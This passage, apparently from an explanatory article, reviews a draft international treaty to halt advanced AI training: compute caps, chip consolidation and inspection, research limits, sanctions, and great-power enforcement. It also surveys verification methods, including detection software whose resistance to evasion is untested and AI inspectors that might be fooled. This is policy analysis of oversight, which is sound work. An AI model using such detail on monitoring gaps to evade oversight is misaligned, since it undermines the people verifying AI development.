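These limits are low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would forbid training another one like it. People could keep using existing models above the limit but could not train them much further. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, a run at the lower limit costs about $8,400 and a run at the upper limit about $840,000. So the treaty would affect universities and small firms as well as the largest companies, although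 inspectors could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

States would have 120 days to put every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in declared sites that inspectors can monitor. Private owners could keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies make them. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors.

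Gathering the chips also makes them easier to disable if a state breaks the treaty. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips instead. A state might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others far more warning, but the world would also lose the safe uses of AI. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips, accepting a shorter breakout time and relying on inspectors to notice an attempt.

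Limits on chips would not be enough for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. The amount needed has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, within three years one chip could do work that takes 16 today. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training methods and better chips. Governments would keep track of leading researchers, and American and Chinese officials would interview them. The proposal describes this as manageable because the top companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

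One of the draft's assumptions is out of date. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could do little to help build superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. AI systems now do a growing share of the leading companies' research. Under a treaty signed today, inspectors would probably also have to monitor how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more intrusive.

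### Precedents, penalties and exit

The draft cites precedents for nearly every article. A 1974 treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, much as the draft would cap AI training runs. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear plants with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Since 1946, American law has restricted many nuclear secrets from the moment somebody discovers them, even in private work.

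Scher and colleagues point out that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, not that it will work. They model their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which no member has ever requested. Their version is weaker in one respect, because the United States and China must both approve a search, which lets either block one on its own territory. No member can do that alone under the Convention. The draft agreement relies more on inspectors stationed at declared sites, each country's spies, and whistleblowers, to whom members must offer asylum.

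Members first punish a violator with trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans. If these fail, any member may take "protective actions", such as sabotaging a project through cyberattacks, seizing its chips or bombing its hardware, and the others agree not to retaliate. The attacker must publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the danger has passed. It may not use the attack to change a government or take territory. The treaty includes the same threat that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, but adds rules for using it. Carrying out that threat against a nuclear power would be as dangerous under the treaty as without it.

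A state could leave the agreement on 12 months' notice, but first it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Other states could still attack it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that these terms go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties, and concede that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the consequences. Nobody could force the United States or China to hand over its chips. Such harsh exit terms also make signing riskier, so fewer states may be willing to join. But only members could buy AI chips freely, an incentive to join much like the ozone treaty's trade ban.

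### Who would hold power under the treaty

An executive council would run the treaty, at first with only two members, the United States and China. Each could veto any decision, and together they could amend the treaty, while other parties to the treaty could only make recommendations. The two countries would enforce the treaty on each other and, as great powers, on everyone else. This is more openly great-power enforcement than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the superpowers can't rewrite by themselves. The paper defends a small council because it can act quickly, and expects it to expand.

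Governments would also gain power at home, because they would know where the important chips are, decide which research is legal and monitor some scientists. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse this power, but argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. This is a fair point if such a system is coming soon. If it is decades away, governments would gain these powers long before the danger they are meant to prevent.

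### Which checks exist now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of checks on large-scale AI.

| Layer | How it works | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips record traces of their own activity | Some versions exist, but not ones secure enough for rivals |
| Network taps | Devices read data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | No |
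| Sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers repeat part of the declared work | No |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Yes |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Yes |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and other sources | Yes |

The three verification layers that are ready depend on people. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 87.5 per cent of the time. But they may not be independent, because a small group of loyal staff could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that inspectors could also count the chips in a data centre and install cameras immediately, if its government let them in.

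Estimates of how long the technical layers would take vary. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device in under two years and then add it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates 20 mechanisms, finds that treaties most need the least mature ones. For meters inside chips, it cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then another four years to spread widely enough. If work started now, the meters would be in place between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then chip production may have spread to more countries, making it harder to control.

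The circuits might be cheap. One proposal would put 10,000 locks on each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together, they would need less than half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Developing the locks and replacing older chips would probably cost much more.

Software that recognises AI training from a computer's power use and network traffic has reached 95 per cent accuracy when operators cooperate. Even at that accuracy, most alarms would be false if violations were rare. If 10 of 1,000 jobs were forbidden and the software judged 95 per cent of each kind correctly, it would flag about 9 or 10 forbidden jobs and about 50 permitted ones, so only about one alarm in six would be real. Nobody has systematically tested how the software performs when an operator is trying to evade detection.

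### What inspectors would learn inside a data centre

Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often substitute for missing technology. If no device can prove what a chip is doing, an inspector can examine the code on site. But Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between openness and secrecy matters most here, because a data centre may hold a company's most valuable model, its customers' records and the work of an intelligence agency. An inspector who copied the model could give it to a rival that had not paid to train it. The draft treaty would let sensitive sites have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic checks, but those may be the sites that rivals most want to see.

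AI might help by doing the inspecting. Both governments could choose an AI system that examines a rival's model and code in a sealed computer, reports only whether they comply, and then deletes what it saw. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest such inspections. The system would be close to the independent inspector that Coe and Vaynman have in mind.

However, each government would have to trust the AI inspector and the computer it runs on. It would need to know that the other side hadn't tampered with the inspector and that a clever opponent couldn't fool it. Scher and Thiergart say the approach depends on favourable developments in AI. The technology could greatly ease the trade-off, but only after researchers have learned to verify what an AI system will do. That is also one of the main problems the treaty is meant to give them time to solve.

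Scher and Thiergart also suggest training AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. If such systems did most of a country's research, its government might struggle to run a secret programme without them. In 2024 they thought such training was probably feasible, with a few years of work, for the systems of the time, but possibly very difficult for more advanced ones.

Cheap automatic monitoring could also help a government watch its own citizens. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that verification could centralise information and power. It recommends monitoring only activities that use thousands of chips, and requiring several parties to approve any use of devices that can shut chips down. The draft treaty's limit of 16 chips is far stricter and would have governments monitor much more activity.

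### One project for the whole world

The most centralised proposal is to let only one organisation build advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) describe such a body in *Multinational AGI Consortium*. Its member states would ban all other advanced AI development, pay for a single secure laboratory and share the benefits. Scher and colleagues also mention a globally monitored project, but as one possible condition for ending the halt they propose.

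A single project would end the race among its members, so none of them would need to cut corners on safety to stay ahead. It would also make violations easier to define, because any other large project would be illegal whatever its purpose. But China could easily see an American-led project as a way to preserve the American lead, which is how the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

To keep the project's monopoly, governments would still have to police everyone else, with much the same inspectors, chip controls and threats as under the draft treaty. The project would also have the world's most powerful AI. The research group Forethought argued in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that even merging the efforts of Western countries would probably concentrate power dangerously.

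Members could divide control, for instance by requiring several governments to approve each new model. Such rules might restrain the project's staff, but the data centres would still be in some country, and the host could send in soldiers. Spreading the data centres over several countries would reduce that danger but give each host a chance to copy the models. A member that left could also take a copy, along with what its scientists had learned.
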